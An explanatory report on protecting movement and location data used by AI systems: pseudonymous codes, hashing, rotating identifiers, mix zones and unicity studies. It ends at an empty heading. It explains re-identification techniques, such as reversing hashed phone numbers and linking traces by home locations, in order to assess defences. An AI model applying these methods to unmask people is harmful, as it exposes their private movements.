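# Pseudonymous identifiers and avoiding real-time collection as privacy safeguards for movement and location data in AI systems

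## What do AI systems record about people's movements, and how is this data usually protected?

Phones, watches and fitness bands record where people go, how they move and what surrounds them. Researchers and companies train AI systems on these records, and some AI products read them directly to answer a question. The records are sensitive because they show where someone sleeps, works and sees a doctor. The people who collect them usually replace each person's name with a code, or pseudonymous identifier, that links that person's records. Many also avoid real-time collection, in which the device sends each reading to a server immediately or within minutes. Instead, the phone stores its readings and sends them together later, for example once a night, in a batched upload. At universities, an ethics board (an institutional review board in the United States) reviews research on people before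 it starts.

These precautions take little effort, and each protects against some privacy risks. The remaining risks depend on what the device recorded and who obtains the data.

### What the devices record

A phone works out its location from GPS satellites, nearby Wi-Fi access points and cell towers. Leith (2026), in *Decoding What iOS Location Services Send to Apple*, decrypted the traffic between one iPhone 8 and Apple's location servers. The GPS positions were accurate to about 5 metres. The identifier of a Wi-Fi access point placed the phone within tens of metres, and that of a cell tower within hundreds, if Apple knew the location of the access point or tower. Wi-Fi also fills gaps in GPS data. For *Cross-platform Prediction of Depression Treatment Outcome Using Location Sensory Data on Smartphones* (2025), researchers combined GPS with a log of the access points that each patient's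 phone had joined, using the access point's position as the patient's. Apple's *Location Services & Privacy* explains that an iPhone owner can give an app either a precise or an approximate location. A time-ordered record of one person's or device's positions or sensor readings is called a trace.

Motion data comes mainly from the accelerometer, which measures acceleration along three axes, and the gyroscope, which measures rotation. Together they reveal steps, posture and whether someone is on a bus or a bicycle. Continuous recording drains the battery, so many apps record only at intervals. In *Exploring the predictive capacity of smartphone-based digital phenotyping*, a study of pain in people with advanced cancer and their caregivers, the phone recorded for 90 seconds and then paused for 810, or about six minutes of GPS an hour. In *A Survey on Privacy in Mobile Participatory Sensing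 Applications*, Christin, Reinhardt and colleagues (2011) warned that accelerometer readings are not as harmless as they look beside location records, partly because a person's gait can hint at their identity.

Environmental data describes a person's surroundings, such as sound, light, air pressure, temperature and radio signals. The phone app in *ADHD remote technology and ADHD transition*, a protocol for a study of adolescents, records ambient noise, ambient light and Bluetooth connections. It uses a limited form of on-device processing for audio, extracting features on the phone and sending only those, so the raw recording never leaves the phone.

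These kinds of data overlap. A list of the Wi-Fi access points in range describes a device's surroundings, but it also reveals the device's location to anyone with a map of access points. Devices don't keep the kinds separate either. During four car commutes, the phone that Leith monitored sent Apple its GPS positions, the signal strengths of cell towers and access points, air pressure, temperature, compass readings, step counts and a label for its current motion, such as sitting in a stationary vehicle.

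### What AI systems do with it

AI systems use movement data to predict where people will go next. *Secrets Everywhere* (2026) compares places to words and a person's trace to a sentence, so the model predicts the next place much as a language model predicts the next word. Accuracy on city datasets often exceeds 80 to 90%. This is possible only because people repeat their movements, which also makes their traces easy to recognise. Researchers also use movement data in simulations. For *AVSim* (2025), a model of how diseases spread, they logged the GPS positions of 100 volunteers every five minutes for 21 days.

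AI systems use motion data for activity recognition, which means labelling sensor readings as activities such as walking, cycling or sleeping. *Inertia-1* (2026) draws on more than 18.2 million hours of accelerometer data, and its models also predict disease and detect freezing of gait, when a walker suddenly cannot take the next step. In *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data*, Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a health model on the readings of five million people and tested it on 35 prediction tasks, from heart disease to sleep and mental health. They then connected it to a health assistant built on a language model. Clinicians rated the assistant's answers as safer and more personal when it could use the model's predictions than when it had only the wearable data.

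General assistants also use location, though for simpler purposes. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, the chatbot may estimate a user's location from their internet address, and users can choose to share their device's location, which is off by default. OpenAI does not separately store the precise location, but nearby places mentioned in an answer stay in the chat history until the user deletes them, and OpenAI may pass the location to outside providers of local information. Assistants that act unprompted would need much more data. Bemmann (2024) argues in *Privacy Preserving User Quantification with Smartphone Sensing* that personal agents built on language models need a detailed understanding of the user's situation. If that is right, companies have a commercial incentive to collect more detailed data, whatever the privacy advice.

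### Where a reading goes, and who could misuse it

Take a single reading: a position at ten past nine in the morning, at the door of a clinic.

Collection starts when a phone's owner gives an app permission to read the phone's location. The app may contain ready-made code from other companies, and that code can read the location too. Collins (2026), in *Are your Android apps secretly sharing your location with advertisers?*, reports that some apps send precise locations to advertisers, the military and data brokers (companies that buy and sell personal data), in some cases because developers had accidentally left a setting on. A broker can therefore obtain a record of a clinic visit, for example, before any researcher has seen it.

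If the app is collecting data for a study, it next stores the reading on the phone. A thief who unlocks the phone could read it there, and so could a partner or ex-partner who knows the passcode. The longer the readings stay on the phone, the more these people could find.

The phone then uploads the data it has recorded. Encryption stops outsiders from reading the data in transit, but Christin and colleagues point out that the upload schedule and the phone's network address also reveal something about where the phone is. If the upload is live, a stalker who gains access to the receiving end learns where the person is now and can go there. The risk is deadlier for soldiers. *US soldier's personal phones allowed enemies to track positions and target troops* (Amir, 2026) describes a Pentagon disclosure that enemies had done this in real time. Mobile operators also hold location data, however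 the study handles its uploads. Techdirt's *location data* page reported that in June 2026 the US Supreme Court sided 8 to 1 with the telecoms regulator's effort to fine AT&T and Verizon over the sale of access to customers' locations.

The main worry on the server is an employee or researcher who misuses legitimate access. Christin and colleagues conclude that participants' privacy depends primarily on the people who run the project, since they can see the readings and decide who else can. An attacker who breaks into the server gets everyone's readings at once. Police may also demand or obtain them, and Collins notes that law enforcement has already launched operations using data from invasive apps.

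Movement data often passes through several servers. In the South African study *Leveraging Smartphone Mobility Data to Understand HIV Risk*, phones uploaded data every hour to a server hosted by the software company Avicenna, and the data then moved to a research institute's own database. Utrecht University's *Privacy Statement* for an air-pollution project names one contractor for the app and another for the GPS sensors. Once the university has a copy in its own database, it has the contractors' data deleted, three times a year for the app and every two months for the sensors. Until the data is deleted, an insider at either contractor could also misuse it.

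The reading may pass from the server into a training set, which gives the engineers who build the model a copy. A model can also memorise parts of its training data, so someone who never saw the dataset may be able to recover the reading by querying the model.

The last stage is publication, when the main privacy concern is what recipients might do with the data. *OpenMHC* (2026) gives qualified researchers access to more than 67 million hours of wearable recordings from 11,894 participants. Publishers often alter the data first. For *EmoPhone* (2026), the research team scrambled the phone numbers in call logs with a one-way function, replaced Wi-Fi and Bluetooth identifiers, and shifted each participant's longitude by a random amount, which preserved the pattern of movement but hid the exact places. After release, the publisher has little control. If a participant in the Utrecht project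 withdraws, the university will tell outside researchers to stop using the data under that participant's code, but this works only if they comply.

The harm from that one reading depends on who gets it. An employer who sees repeated hospital visits may infer an illness, and attendance at political events reveals a person's opinions. Data brokers already sell such inferences. The Star's *Your phone knows you're at the doctor, and data brokers do, too* (2026) describes people who complain that brokers tracked them through their phones, combined the locations with other data, inferred health problems and sold the results to companies that push unproven treatments. A stalker may be much more interested in where the person will be tomorrow than in the clinic visit.

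### The usual safeguards

Breda University of Applied Sciences' *Experience Lab Data Collector Privacy Statement* (2026) is a good example of what volunteers read before they agree to tracking. The Dutch university uses the Data Collector app to study how people move through tourist and leisure areas. The app collects precise GPS positions, altitude and speed, high-frequency accelerometer readings, nearby Bluetooth beacons and the exact time of every event. It doesn't ask for a name, email address or password. Each participant gets a code such as "P001", and the server keeps an identifier for the phone in a private registry, separate from the movement logs. Recording starts when the participant taps a button and stops when they tap again or the session reaches its time limit. Only authorised staff can see the raw data, which the university may keep for up to ten years. The statement follows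 the guidelines of the university's research ethics committee.

The Breda app lacks one of the usual safeguards, a meaningful delay in sending data. It transmits every 60 seconds, under the heading "Real-Time Sync". In *Deep Learning-Based Detection of Cognitive Impairment from Passive Smartphone Sensing* (2025), a study of adults aged 65 and over, phones upload data in batches, only on Wi-Fi and only while they are charging or have at least half their battery left. These conditions seem meant to save battery and mobile data, and any privacy gain may be a side effect.

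The code is meant to keep people who read the movement logs from seeing whose they are. The batched upload is meant to keep anyone who gains access to the server from learning where a participant is at that moment. The ethics board's job is to make sure, before data collection begins, that the risks are reasonable and that volunteers know what they are agreeing to.

Breda's codes are a form of pseudonymisation, which means replacing direct identifiers, such as names, with codes and keeping the information that reverses them separately. Utrecht applies the same principle to its staff. Researchers who can see the movement data cannot see the contact details, which only a separately authorised researcher can open. Anonymisation goes much further and means changing the data so that no one can identify the people in it by any means they are reasonably likely to use. Breda does not claim to do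 this, because "Broad or anonymized data is insufficient for our research questions". Others use the words more loosely. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *TRACKEUR privacy statement* (2019) describes the login to a tracking app as "anonymous", yet the university stores the traces under a pseudonym for ten years after the final publication.

The difference matters because of re-identification, which means linking a record without a name to a particular named person. An attacker usually needs auxiliary information to do this, meaning whatever they already know about the person from outside the dataset, such as a home address, a workplace or a dated holiday photo. Coded movement traces contain many details that this information can match. Zhu, Schoedel and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Phenotyping of Lifestyle Profiles and Mental Well-Being in German Adults*, followed the standard procedure,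 with ethics approval, encrypted transfer and random eight-character codes. As a routine step in describing their sample, they also detected the home locations of 477 participants from the coded GPS data, to map where in Germany they lived. They published the map only in aggregated form, and nothing suggests that anyone was harmed.

### An example study

This report's running example is an invented study that follows 5,000 volunteers for 90 days to train a model that predicts where people go next. An app records each volunteer's position every five minutes, which produces 288 positions a day and 25,920 per person over the whole period, or about 130 million in all. The interval is realistic because *AVSim* used the same one, as did the South African study until it switched to every 30 minutes.

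Each volunteer receives a random code on joining. The research team keeps the list that matches codes to names on a separate machine, and few people can open it. The phone stores the day's positions and uploads them at night over an encrypted connection. An ethics board has approved the plan. Each row of the main file holds a code, a time, a latitude and a longitude. The code stays the same for all 90 days because a model must be able to link a person's rows to learn their routine.

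## How does a pseudonymous identifier work, and does changing it help?

How well a code hides a volunteer's name depends on how the team makes it, and whether anyone else could make it too.

### Random codes, hashes and keys

The example study uses the simplest method. A computer assigns each volunteer a random code, such as K7Q2, and a separate key table matches the codes to names. Because the code is random, nobody can calculate the name from it. However, a thief who copies the table gets all 5,000 names. Deleting the table removes this way of tracing codes back to names, even for the study team.

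A key table is inconvenient when several organisations need to recognise the same person, or when nobody wants to maintain a list of names. Many companies therefore calculate the code from something they already hold, such as a phone number or email address. They use a hash function, which turns any input into a string of fixed length. The same input always gives the same output, and there is no practical formula for calculating the input from the output.

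An attacker doesn't need such a formula. A ten-digit phone number has at most 10^10 possible values, so the attacker can hash all of them and look for the output that matches the code. Tom's Hardware's *Tests show $30,000 AI GPUs are terrible password crackers* gives the speed of one RTX 5090, a graphics card for gamers, as about 27.7 billion hashes a second with the common function SHA-256. The whole list then takes:

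10^10 ÷ (2.77 × 10^10 per second) ≈ 0.36 seconds

That one list works for every person in the file. An attacker who already knows the target's number needs only a single hash.

Some hash functions, such as bcrypt, are deliberately slow. *RTX 5090 Bcrypt speeds* (maxdha, 2025), a post on a password-recovery forum, reported about 9,900 bcrypt hashes a second per card at a setting of 1,024 rounds. At that speed, hashing the list of phone numbers takes about 12 days with one card, or one day with 12. Bcrypt also mixes a random value, called a salt, into each input, so the attacker has to start again for each person. This makes unmasking a whole file much slower, but it does much less to protect one person the attacker wants to find.

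The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which brings cases over misleading privacy claims, has warned companies about this for years. Its former chief technologist, Ed Felten, noted in 2012 that guessing could reverse the hash of a US Social Security number in less time than it takes to get a cup of coffee. *No, hashing still doesn't make your data anonymous* (2024), by FTC staff, repeats his point and puts the time at seconds.

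A hashed identifier can still be used to track a phone, even if nobody reverses the hash. Nomi, a company that tracked shoppers in stores, hashed each phone's hardware address before storing it, but could still recognise the phone because the hash stayed the same from visit to visit. Hashing can also be undone. The online counselling service BetterHelp sent hashed email addresses to Facebook, and the FTC alleged that BetterHelp knew Facebook would undo the hashing. A company with a large list of email addresses can do this by hashing its own list and looking for matches. According to the complaint, Facebook learned who was seeking counselling and used this to target advertisements. The FTC considers data anonymous only if nobody can ever connect it to a person again, a standard few movement datasets could meet.

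A keyed hash fixes the guessing problem. The organisation mixes a long secret key into the phone number before hashing it, so an attacker without the key cannot produce the outputs to compare. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, and the graphics card above would need about 4 × 10^20 years to try them all. *EmoPhone* scrambles the phone numbers in call logs with a one-way function, and the protection this gives depends on such a key. Whoever holds the key can still recompute anyone's code, and if it leaks, an attacker can again try every phone number in a third of a second.

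### What a well-kept code protects

Suppose a thief copies the main file of the example study but not the key table. The thief has every volunteer's positions but no names, phone numbers or email addresses, so the file is close to useless to someone who wants contact details to sell. Identifying K7Q2 would take further work and some outside knowledge.

Codes also help protect volunteers' privacy from people working on the project. If an engineer's neighbour was a volunteer and the file contained names, the engineer could come across the neighbour's data by accident while checking for errors, or find it with a single search out of curiosity. With codes, the engineer would have to look up the neighbour's house on a map and search for traces that end there, which is harder to do by accident and harder to excuse afterwards. Codes also let an organisation disclose data in stages. When police served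 Google with warrants for data on every phone near a crime scene, Google provided codes first and account names later.

None of this protects volunteers from someone who can open both files, or from a court that orders the team to do so. K7Q2 also still links 25,920 positions, and a few of them may be enough to single out one volunteer. Researchers measure this as unicity.

Beresford and Stajano (2003), in *Location Privacy in Pervasive Computing*, tried this on people at a research laboratory in Cambridge, England. Almost every researcher there wore a small ultrasonic transmitter, which a system in the building could usually locate to within 3 centimetres. Beresford and Stajano took location data recorded under long-term pseudonyms and checked where each pseudonym spent most of its time, and which one spent the most time at each desk. These two checks identified every user correctly. The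 test was easy because it covered a single office where people had their own desks. But in the example study, a volunteer's home identifies them in the same way as a desk, and people spend even more time at home.

### Two people at a crossing

Beresford and Stajano proposed that people change their pseudonyms often, even while a system is tracking them. This splits one long trace into many short ones, and an attacker has to work out which belong to the same person.

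If the system records positions every second, changing a person's code in plain view achieves nothing, because an observer can see one code stop in the middle of a corridor and another start a step further on. To prevent this, Beresford and Stajano introduced the mix zone, an area in which no application receives anyone's location. People enter under their old codes and leave under new ones. The group of people who pass through during the same period is the anonymity set. A mix zone requires a trusted system that knows everyone's position and withholds it from the applications. Beresford and Stajano treated the applications as a single hostile observer because the applications might share their data.

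Suppose two volunteers enter a mix zone at a crossing at the same moment, K7Q2 from the east and R5TN from the west. Shortly afterwards they leave under new identifiers, M3XD to the east and W8PL to the west. Either both walked straight on or both turned back. If the observer has no reason to prefer one explanation, each has a probability of one half. The uncertainty is then log₂ 2 = 1 bit, the maximum for two people.

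If K7Q2 changes codes while alone at the crossing, one code goes in and one comes out. The anonymity set has one member, so the uncertainty is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. The observer can link the two codes with certainty, so the change gives no protection.

Two people may also give much less than one bit of uncertainty, because people tend to keep walking. Suppose each volunteer goes straight on with probability 3/4 and turns back with probability 1/4. The chance that both go straight on is 9/16, and the chance that both turn back is 1/16. In the other cases both would leave on the same side, which the observer knows did not happen. So the odds are 9 to 1 that both went straight on, and an observer who guesses this will be right nine times out of ten. The uncertainty is only 0.47 bits, even though the anonymity set still has two members.

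The odds were far worse in the Cambridge laboratory, where Beresford and Stajano used past movements through a hallway to analyse this same situation. When two people entered from opposite ends and left at opposite ends, the probability that both had gone straight on was 99.9%, which left 0.012 bits of uncertainty.

The laboratory was also too empty. Over two weeks of office hours, with more than 3.4 million recorded positions, the hallway gave an anonymity set of two only if the system updated locations every eight minutes or less often. A larger mix zone, covering the corridors and stairs of all three floors, reached an average of two with updates every 15 seconds. But walking from one end to the other took about 50 seconds, and more than half of the movements covered less than 10 metres, so someone on the third floor was unlikely to be confused with someone on the second. Beresford and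 Stajano concluded that changing codes didn't give adequate privacy in that building, though they expected it to work better for mobile phones across a city.

For a study, the number of participants matters more than the size of the city, because passers-by who aren't in the data can't be confused with a participant who changes codes. In a city of a million people, the 5,000 volunteers are one resident in 200, so a station hall of 400 people would contain two of them on average. At most other places and times, a volunteer would change codes with no other volunteer nearby.

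### Rejoining the pieces from position and speed

Researchers have tested changing pseudonyms most thoroughly on cars. In planned road-safety systems, each car broadcasts its position between one and ten times a second so that nearby cars can avoid it. Anyone with a receiver in range can listen. The cars sign their messages under pseudonyms and switch to new ones as they drive.

*Privacy in Inter-Vehicular Networks* (Wiedersheim, Ma and colleagues, 2010) tested this by simulating up to 250 cars on one square kilometre of Boston streets for 1,000 seconds. The simulated attacker received every message. Its tracking program, based on a method for following aircraft, uses a car's last position and velocity to predict where its next message should come from. Among the messages that could plausibly belong to the car, it gives the highest probability to those closest to the prediction. A car heading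 north at 14 metres a second should be about 14 metres further north one second later, and few other cars could be there.

The program could follow cars even when every message carried a new pseudonym, so that the attacker couldn't use pseudonyms to link messages. With fairly few cars, each sending at least one message a second, it followed the average car correctly for about 800 of the 1,000 seconds. In denser traffic this fell to about 700. Almost all the errors happened at intersections, where paths crossed. When cars kept each pseudonym for four seconds or longer, the program followed them for nearly the whole simulation, because the unchanged pseudonym linked a car's messages when paths were hard to tell apart. Real systems may keep a pseudonym for minutes.

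Cars were also easier to follow when few of them had radios. The average tracking time rose above 900 seconds when only 10 or 20% had one, because cars without radios sent no signals that could be mistaken for those of the car being followed.

The tracker performed much worse either when cars sent messages at most once every two seconds or when Wiedersheim and colleagues added random errors, typically of a metre or two, to each position. Both changes would also impair the safety functions that the messages exist for. Real GPS errors may protect privacy less than the simulated ones because they tend to drift slowly, which leaves the distance between consecutive positions almost unchanged.

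An attacker who hears everything is a worst case. *How well can your car be tracked*, by Escher, Sontowski and colleagues, simulates a more limited attacker in Luxembourg, with receivers at 50, 100 or 200 junctions, each with a range of 100 metres. The simulated cars follow the rules recommended for Europe on changing pseudonyms. A car takes a new pseudonym when it starts a journey, another after 800 to 1,500 metres, and a third after at least 800 metres more plus two to six minutes of driving. Later changes are much further apart. The rules are meant to split at least 95% of journeys into three or more segments, but only about 81% of cars in the simulation changed pseudonym often enough, since many trips were too short.

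With receivers at 200 junctions, the attacker saw 96% of the 214,315 cars at some point, but only 14% of the pseudonym changes took place within range. For the rest, the attacker had to use typical travel times to guess which car leaving one junction had arrived at another. Escher and colleagues found this harder than earlier work had suggested, so the European rules give some protection against an attacker with gaps in coverage.

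Much of that protection disappears if the attacker also uses the car's length and width, which are in the messages and never change. Among 322,359 cars registered in Luxembourg, 99 had a combination of length and width that no other car shared, and almost 6% shared theirs with fewer than 100 others. Drivers of the 8,703 cars that were all the same size were much better hidden. In a phone study, the phone's model and software version might play the same role, so changing the code may do little if they stay in every row.

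### Rejoining the pieces from habit

Speed is a poor guide in the example study because a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 4 kilometres between two positions recorded five minutes apart. But people are stationary most of the day and return to the same places.

Suppose the team gave every volunteer a new code at midnight. Almost everyone would be at home in bed, so the old code's last position, at 23:55, and the new code's first, at midnight, would be at the same address. The anonymity set would be the volunteers who live in that building. Anyone with the whole file could link the codes and reconnect most of each volunteer's 90 days. Changing codes while people are out in a crowd would work better, but the new trace would still show them returning to the same home in the evening.

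Ströbl and Kapp (2025), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of GPS Trip Data to Trajectory-User Linking Attacks*, tested how much people's travel habits reveal when trip data has no user identifiers. Some cycling projects publish trips this way so that nobody can see which ones belong to the same person. Ströbl and Kapp hid the identifiers in two datasets and tried to work out which trips belonged to the same person. One dataset contained 1,186 trips by 74 people in Berlin, mostly students, over two weeks in 2022. The other had 5,101 trips from 2008 by 73 people in Beijing, many of them Microsoft employees.

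The method first joins trips that look like continuations, where one ends and another soon starts at the same spot with no other candidate nearby. It then looks for homes, assuming that people leave in the morning and return in the evening, and groups the trips that share one. Finally, it merges groups that have unusual places in common. A shared quiet side street, perhaps where someone often stays at a partner's flat, is stronger evidence that two groups belong to the same person than a shared business district, which many commuters visit. Of the three steps, the search for homes contributed the most.

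The groups rarely combined trips from different people, but they often left out some of a person's trips. Ströbl and Kapp imagined an attacker who knows four random places and times from a target's trips and collects every group that contains any of them. They scored the result from 0 to 1, where a high score means the attacker found most of the target's trips and few of anyone else's. The median score was 0.72 in Berlin and 0.28 in Beijing.

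Exposure varied widely around these medians. For the most exposed quarter of people in Berlin, the attacker would recover about 18 of a person's 21 trips, in a set of 19 trips. For the most exposed quarter in Beijing, the attacker would recover about 75 of 113 trips, in a set of 97. People who made more trips were not at greater risk. In Beijing, people who went to places that few others visited were more exposed, though this explained only about 14% of the variation.

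Many fitness apps let users hide the start and end of each trip. Ströbl and Kapp also tested this precaution, cutting 100 to 300 metres from both ends. The median score fell by 0.15 in Berlin but rose slightly in Beijing, so a project can't rely on it without testing it on its own data.

The Berlin result probably overstates the danger for a large dataset. The four known points can come from four different trips, which gives the attacker a good part of a 21-trip record before linking any trips. The method also discards a possible home if more than one trip starts there in the same morning period. With 74 people spread over Berlin this can't happen often, but with tens of thousands of cyclists it would. Ströbl and Kapp instead expect larger and more varied groups to share fewer places and be easier to separate. Both effects seem real, and two datasets of about 70 people can't show which is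 stronger. Their method is simple, and they expect better ones to follow.

### Rotating codes in everyday phones

The largest public trial of changing codes came during the COVID-19 pandemic, when Apple and Google built a system into their phones that warned people who had been near someone infected. Each phone broadcast a code over Bluetooth and stored the codes it received from other phones. According to Google's *Exposure Notification Bluetooth Specification*, the code changed about every 15 minutes so that nobody could track a phone by its signal.

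The codes work much like a keyed hash. In Google's *Exposure Notification Cryptography Specification* (2020), the phone generates a new random key every 24 hours and calculates the day's codes from the key and the time. Without the key, nobody can feasibly tell that two codes came from the same phone. The keys stay on the phone unless its owner tests positive and agrees to upload up to 14 days' worth. The server then publishes the uploaded keys, and other phones use them to recalculate the codes and compare them with the ones they received.

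Anyone else can do the same calculation. For *Mind the GAP* (2020), Baumgärtner, Dmitrienko and colleagues placed phones as receivers at six places in Darmstadt, Germany, while two testers walked around with a simulated version of the app. The recorded codes looked random, but the researchers could reconstruct both routes once they had the testers' daily keys. One tester had gone from a residential area past a clinic, a police station, the city hall and a pub, and then back. The two had also left the city hall together and spent time at the same pub, which suggested that they knew each other.

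Google's specification limits this linking to 24 hours, because each day has its own key. Baumgärtner and colleagues argue that a regular commute would often let an attacker link the days anyway, though they didn't test it. They estimate that 395 to 465 receivers could cover a large share of the traffic in a city of about 160,000 people. A government or a large company could afford that, but the attack works only on people who report an infection, and the changing codes protect everyone else from it.

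An early version had a more basic flaw. NVD's *CVE-2020-13702*, an entry in the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, describes a second temporary identifier in the test version up to 29 May 2020 that let attackers follow a device. As with a car's length and width, changing one identifier does not prevent tracking if other data sent with it can still be used to follow the device.

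According to Apple's documentation dated 11 May 2026, Apple Maps usage data carries an identifier that changes several times an hour and isn't linked to the user's Apple Account. Apple treats information about the ads people see in Maps the same way. Each request for directions gets its own random identifier, which lasts for the whole navigation session. During that session, Apple receives the origin, the destination and, with permission, the phone's position along the way.

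So the points of a single trip stay linked, and a server that stored such trips would have data much like Ströbl and Kapp's. Apple also blurs the beginning of each route and makes precise locations less exact within 24 hours. According to the documentation, Apple uses longer-lived identifiers to measure performance and protect the service, but does not attach them to the account or to other identifying information. The privacy that rotation adds depends partly on keeping those identifiers separate from locations, which users have to trust Apple to do.

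### What rotation costs a study

Apple doesn't need to keep track of who asked for directions, because the next request doesn't depend on the last one. Features that need a history, such as suggested destinations, rely mostly on data that the phone itself generates. Some studies also don't need to follow people over time. A team measuring how fast traffic moves on a road or how many people cross a square needs only short pieces of trace, so it can change identifiers often with almost no effect on its results.

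The example study cannot give volunteers a new code every day, because its model has to learn that a volunteer who went to the gym on the last three Tuesdays will probably go again. With daily codes, the file would contain 450,000 separate one-day traces, with nothing to connect one Tuesday with the next. The team also couldn't match traces to questionnaires or follow changes over the 90 days. It couldn't keep one group of people out of the training data to test the model on strangers either, because the same person might appear in both groups under different codes.

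Changing the codes also makes withdrawal harder. If a volunteer leaves, the team must find and delete that person's rows, which requires a list of all the codes the person has had. Whoever holds that list can join the short pieces back into one long trace. Changing the codes may still be worthwhile if the team keeps the list to itself and gives outside researchers only the short pieces, but it does not protect against an insider with access to both the list and the data.

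Beresford and Stajano found similar problems with applications. A service that remembers someone's preferences can recognise that person under a new code, unless the system stores the preferences elsewhere and alters them slightly each time. Alterations small enough not to make the service worse may not fool an observer. The two also considered withholding locations whenever the anonymity set became too small, but applications would then stop responding. If a study used the same rule, its traces would have gaps, mostly in quiet places and at night.

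If codes changed once a week, each volunteer's record would become 13 pieces of up to 2,016 positions. A model could learn a daily routine from these pieces, though not much about how one week differs from another. An attacker could still match the pieces by their addresses, because each would contain a full week of nights at home and days at work. Shorter pieces would reveal less of the routine to the attacker, but the model would also learn less of it.

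## How many known points single out one person in a pseudonymous dataset?

An attacker looking for one volunteer in the example study may already know a few places where that person has been, such as a conference a colleague remembers them attending or an evening concert shown in a friend's photo. The attacker can search the file for traces that contain all of these places at the right times. If only one trace matches, the attacker has found the volunteer's code and more than 25,000 other positions. Unicity measures how often such a search finds exactly one matching trace.

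### Counting the traces that match

To calculate unicity, a researcher picks a person at random, draws m random points from that person's trace and counts how many traces in the dataset contain all of them. A point is a place together with a time. The person's own trace always matches, so the count is at least one. If it is exactly one, the points single that person out. As a formula:

U(m) = Pr[M(P) = 1]

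Here P is the random set of m points, and M(P) is the number of traces that contain every point in P.

The table shows five invented people with three points each.

| Code | 08:00 | 13:00 | 19:00 | Pairs that single the person out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K7Q2 | Station | University | Gym | 0 of 3 |
| R5TN | Station | University | Cinema | 2 of 3 |
| B4HS | Station | Hospital | Gym | 2 of 3 |
| T9VC | Park | University | Gym | 2 of 3 |
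| J6FE | Park | Hospital | Cinema | 3 of 3 |

Every place has at least two visitors at the time shown, so one point never singles anyone out and U(1) = 0. Each person has three pairs of points, and nine of the 15 pairs match only one trace, so U(2) = 9/15 = 0.6. With all three points, everyone is unique and U(3) = 1. The combination of points identifies these people, even though none of them went anywhere unusual. Any two of J6FE's points are enough to single them out, while every pair of K7Q2's points also matches someone else's trace.

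Real traces contain too many combinations of points to check them all. One volunteer's 90 days in the example study contain about 19 quadrillion sets of four points, so researchers estimate unicity from random draws. They first sort positions into map cells and time slots, because almost every row would be unique with raw GPS coordinates, and an attacker rarely knows to the metre where someone stood. Larger cells and longer slots give more matches and lower unicity, so a unicity figure means little without the cell size and slot length.

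A rough calculation shows why a few known points can be enough to single out one person. Suppose a dataset covers 1.5 million people and each known point fits one person in 100. One point leaves 15,000 candidates, two leave 150, and three leave one or two. After four, the expected number of other people who fit is 0.015. In reality the numbers fall more slowly, because people who live near each other tend to take the same trains and use the same shops, but each new point still removes most of the remaining candidates.

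### From home and work to any four points

The early studies focused on anchors, the places a person returns to regularly. In 2009, Golle and Partridge asked in *On the Anonymity of Home/Work Location Pairs* how many people share both a home area and a work area. They used US Census Bureau data on where 103 million workers in 42 states lived and worked, rather than location traces, and assumed that an attacker could work out both areas from a trace.

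At the level of the census block, which in a city is often a single block of buildings, the median worker was the only person with that combination of home and workplace. The median anonymity set, meaning the number of workers who share a combination, was 21 for census tracts, where about 1,500 workers live on average, and 34,980 for counties. At tract level, 5% of workers were unique and about 24% were in a group of five or fewer. The groups were much larger when only the home or only the workplace was known. The roughly 6% of people who worked in the tract where they lived were also harder to single out.

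The Census Bureau generated these records artificially to protect the real workers, while trying to preserve the links between home and work areas. Golle and Partridge repeated the analysis on three separately generated versions and got nearly identical results.

In 2011, Zang and Bolot analyzed records of more than 30 billion calls by 25 million US customers. They looked at the places where each customer used the phone most, the top two of which are probably home and work. According to *Mobile Network Data for Public Health*, they showed that an attacker who knew customers' home and work addresses could identify up to 35% of them from their two most visited cell towers.

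De Montjoye and colleagues introduced unicity in *Unique in the Crowd* (2013). Rather than focus on anchors, they drew random points from 15 months of phone records covering 1.5 million people, with times given to the hour and places to the nearest antenna. Four points singled out 95% of people, according to *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021). An attacker therefore doesn't need to know where someone lives, because four geotagged posts or chance sightings may be enough to single them out.

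### Larger crowds and coarser data

Adding more people to a dataset can make each person only slightly harder to single out. Farzanehfar and colleagues tested this on three months of phone records from a million people, with hourly times and areas of about one square kilometre. Three points singled out 98% of people in a sample of 100,000 and 93% in the full million. In the full million, two points singled out 69% and four singled out 98%, so one more point offset the tenfold increase in people.

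Researchers had no dataset for a whole country, so they built a statistical model based on how many records people generate, when they generate them, how they divide their time among their usual places, and where the antennas are. Using this model, they estimated that four known points would single out 93% of people in a dataset of 60 million.

They also calculated a lower limit that doesn't depend on the model. Suppose a random person's trace has probability q of containing the known points. The chance that none of the other N − 1 people match is then

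(1 − q)^(N − 1)

This share falls more and more slowly as N grows, so a straight line that continues the slope measured near one million people underestimates it for larger populations. For 60 million people, the line gives 22% with four points and 87% with five. The argument assumes that people's traces are independent of each other, which is wrong for couples who travel together but probably close enough for a whole population.

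Farzanehfar and colleagues also ran the model with 63 different sets of assumptions about how people use their phones. With four known points and 20 million people, unicity averaged 88%, and the lowest result was 43%. Even that is far above the 5% re-identification risk that the UN's Centre for Humanitarian Data treats as acceptable.

In *There goes Wally*, Pyrgelis, Kourtellis and colleagues (2018) measured this directly, using records from a mobile operator with more than 30 million users, whose phones contacted the network 279 times a day on average. The operator gave every user a new code each day, so each trace covered only one day. Three or four points were still enough to single out one trace. Daily codes do little to prevent a match, but they limit what an attacker learns from it to that day. Points in less popular places and during working hours were the most revealing, and people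 who moved around a lot were the easiest to single out.

Making location data coarser reduces the risk of singling someone out, but only slowly. Pyrgelis and colleagues found that making the time slots 12 times longer, or reducing the spatial detail 25-fold, cut the probability of a match by a factor of four at most. In *De-anonymization of Mobility Trajectories*, Wang, Gao and colleagues studied a week of phone records from 2.16 million people in Shanghai and found that five points singled out more than 75% of them. Lengthening the time slots from 30 minutes to four hours lowered unicity by 20%, and widening the cells from 250 metres to a kilometre lowered it by 26%. In the example study, four-hour slots would erase many of the trips that the model is supposed to predict.

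### How researchers found the city and dates behind YJMob100K

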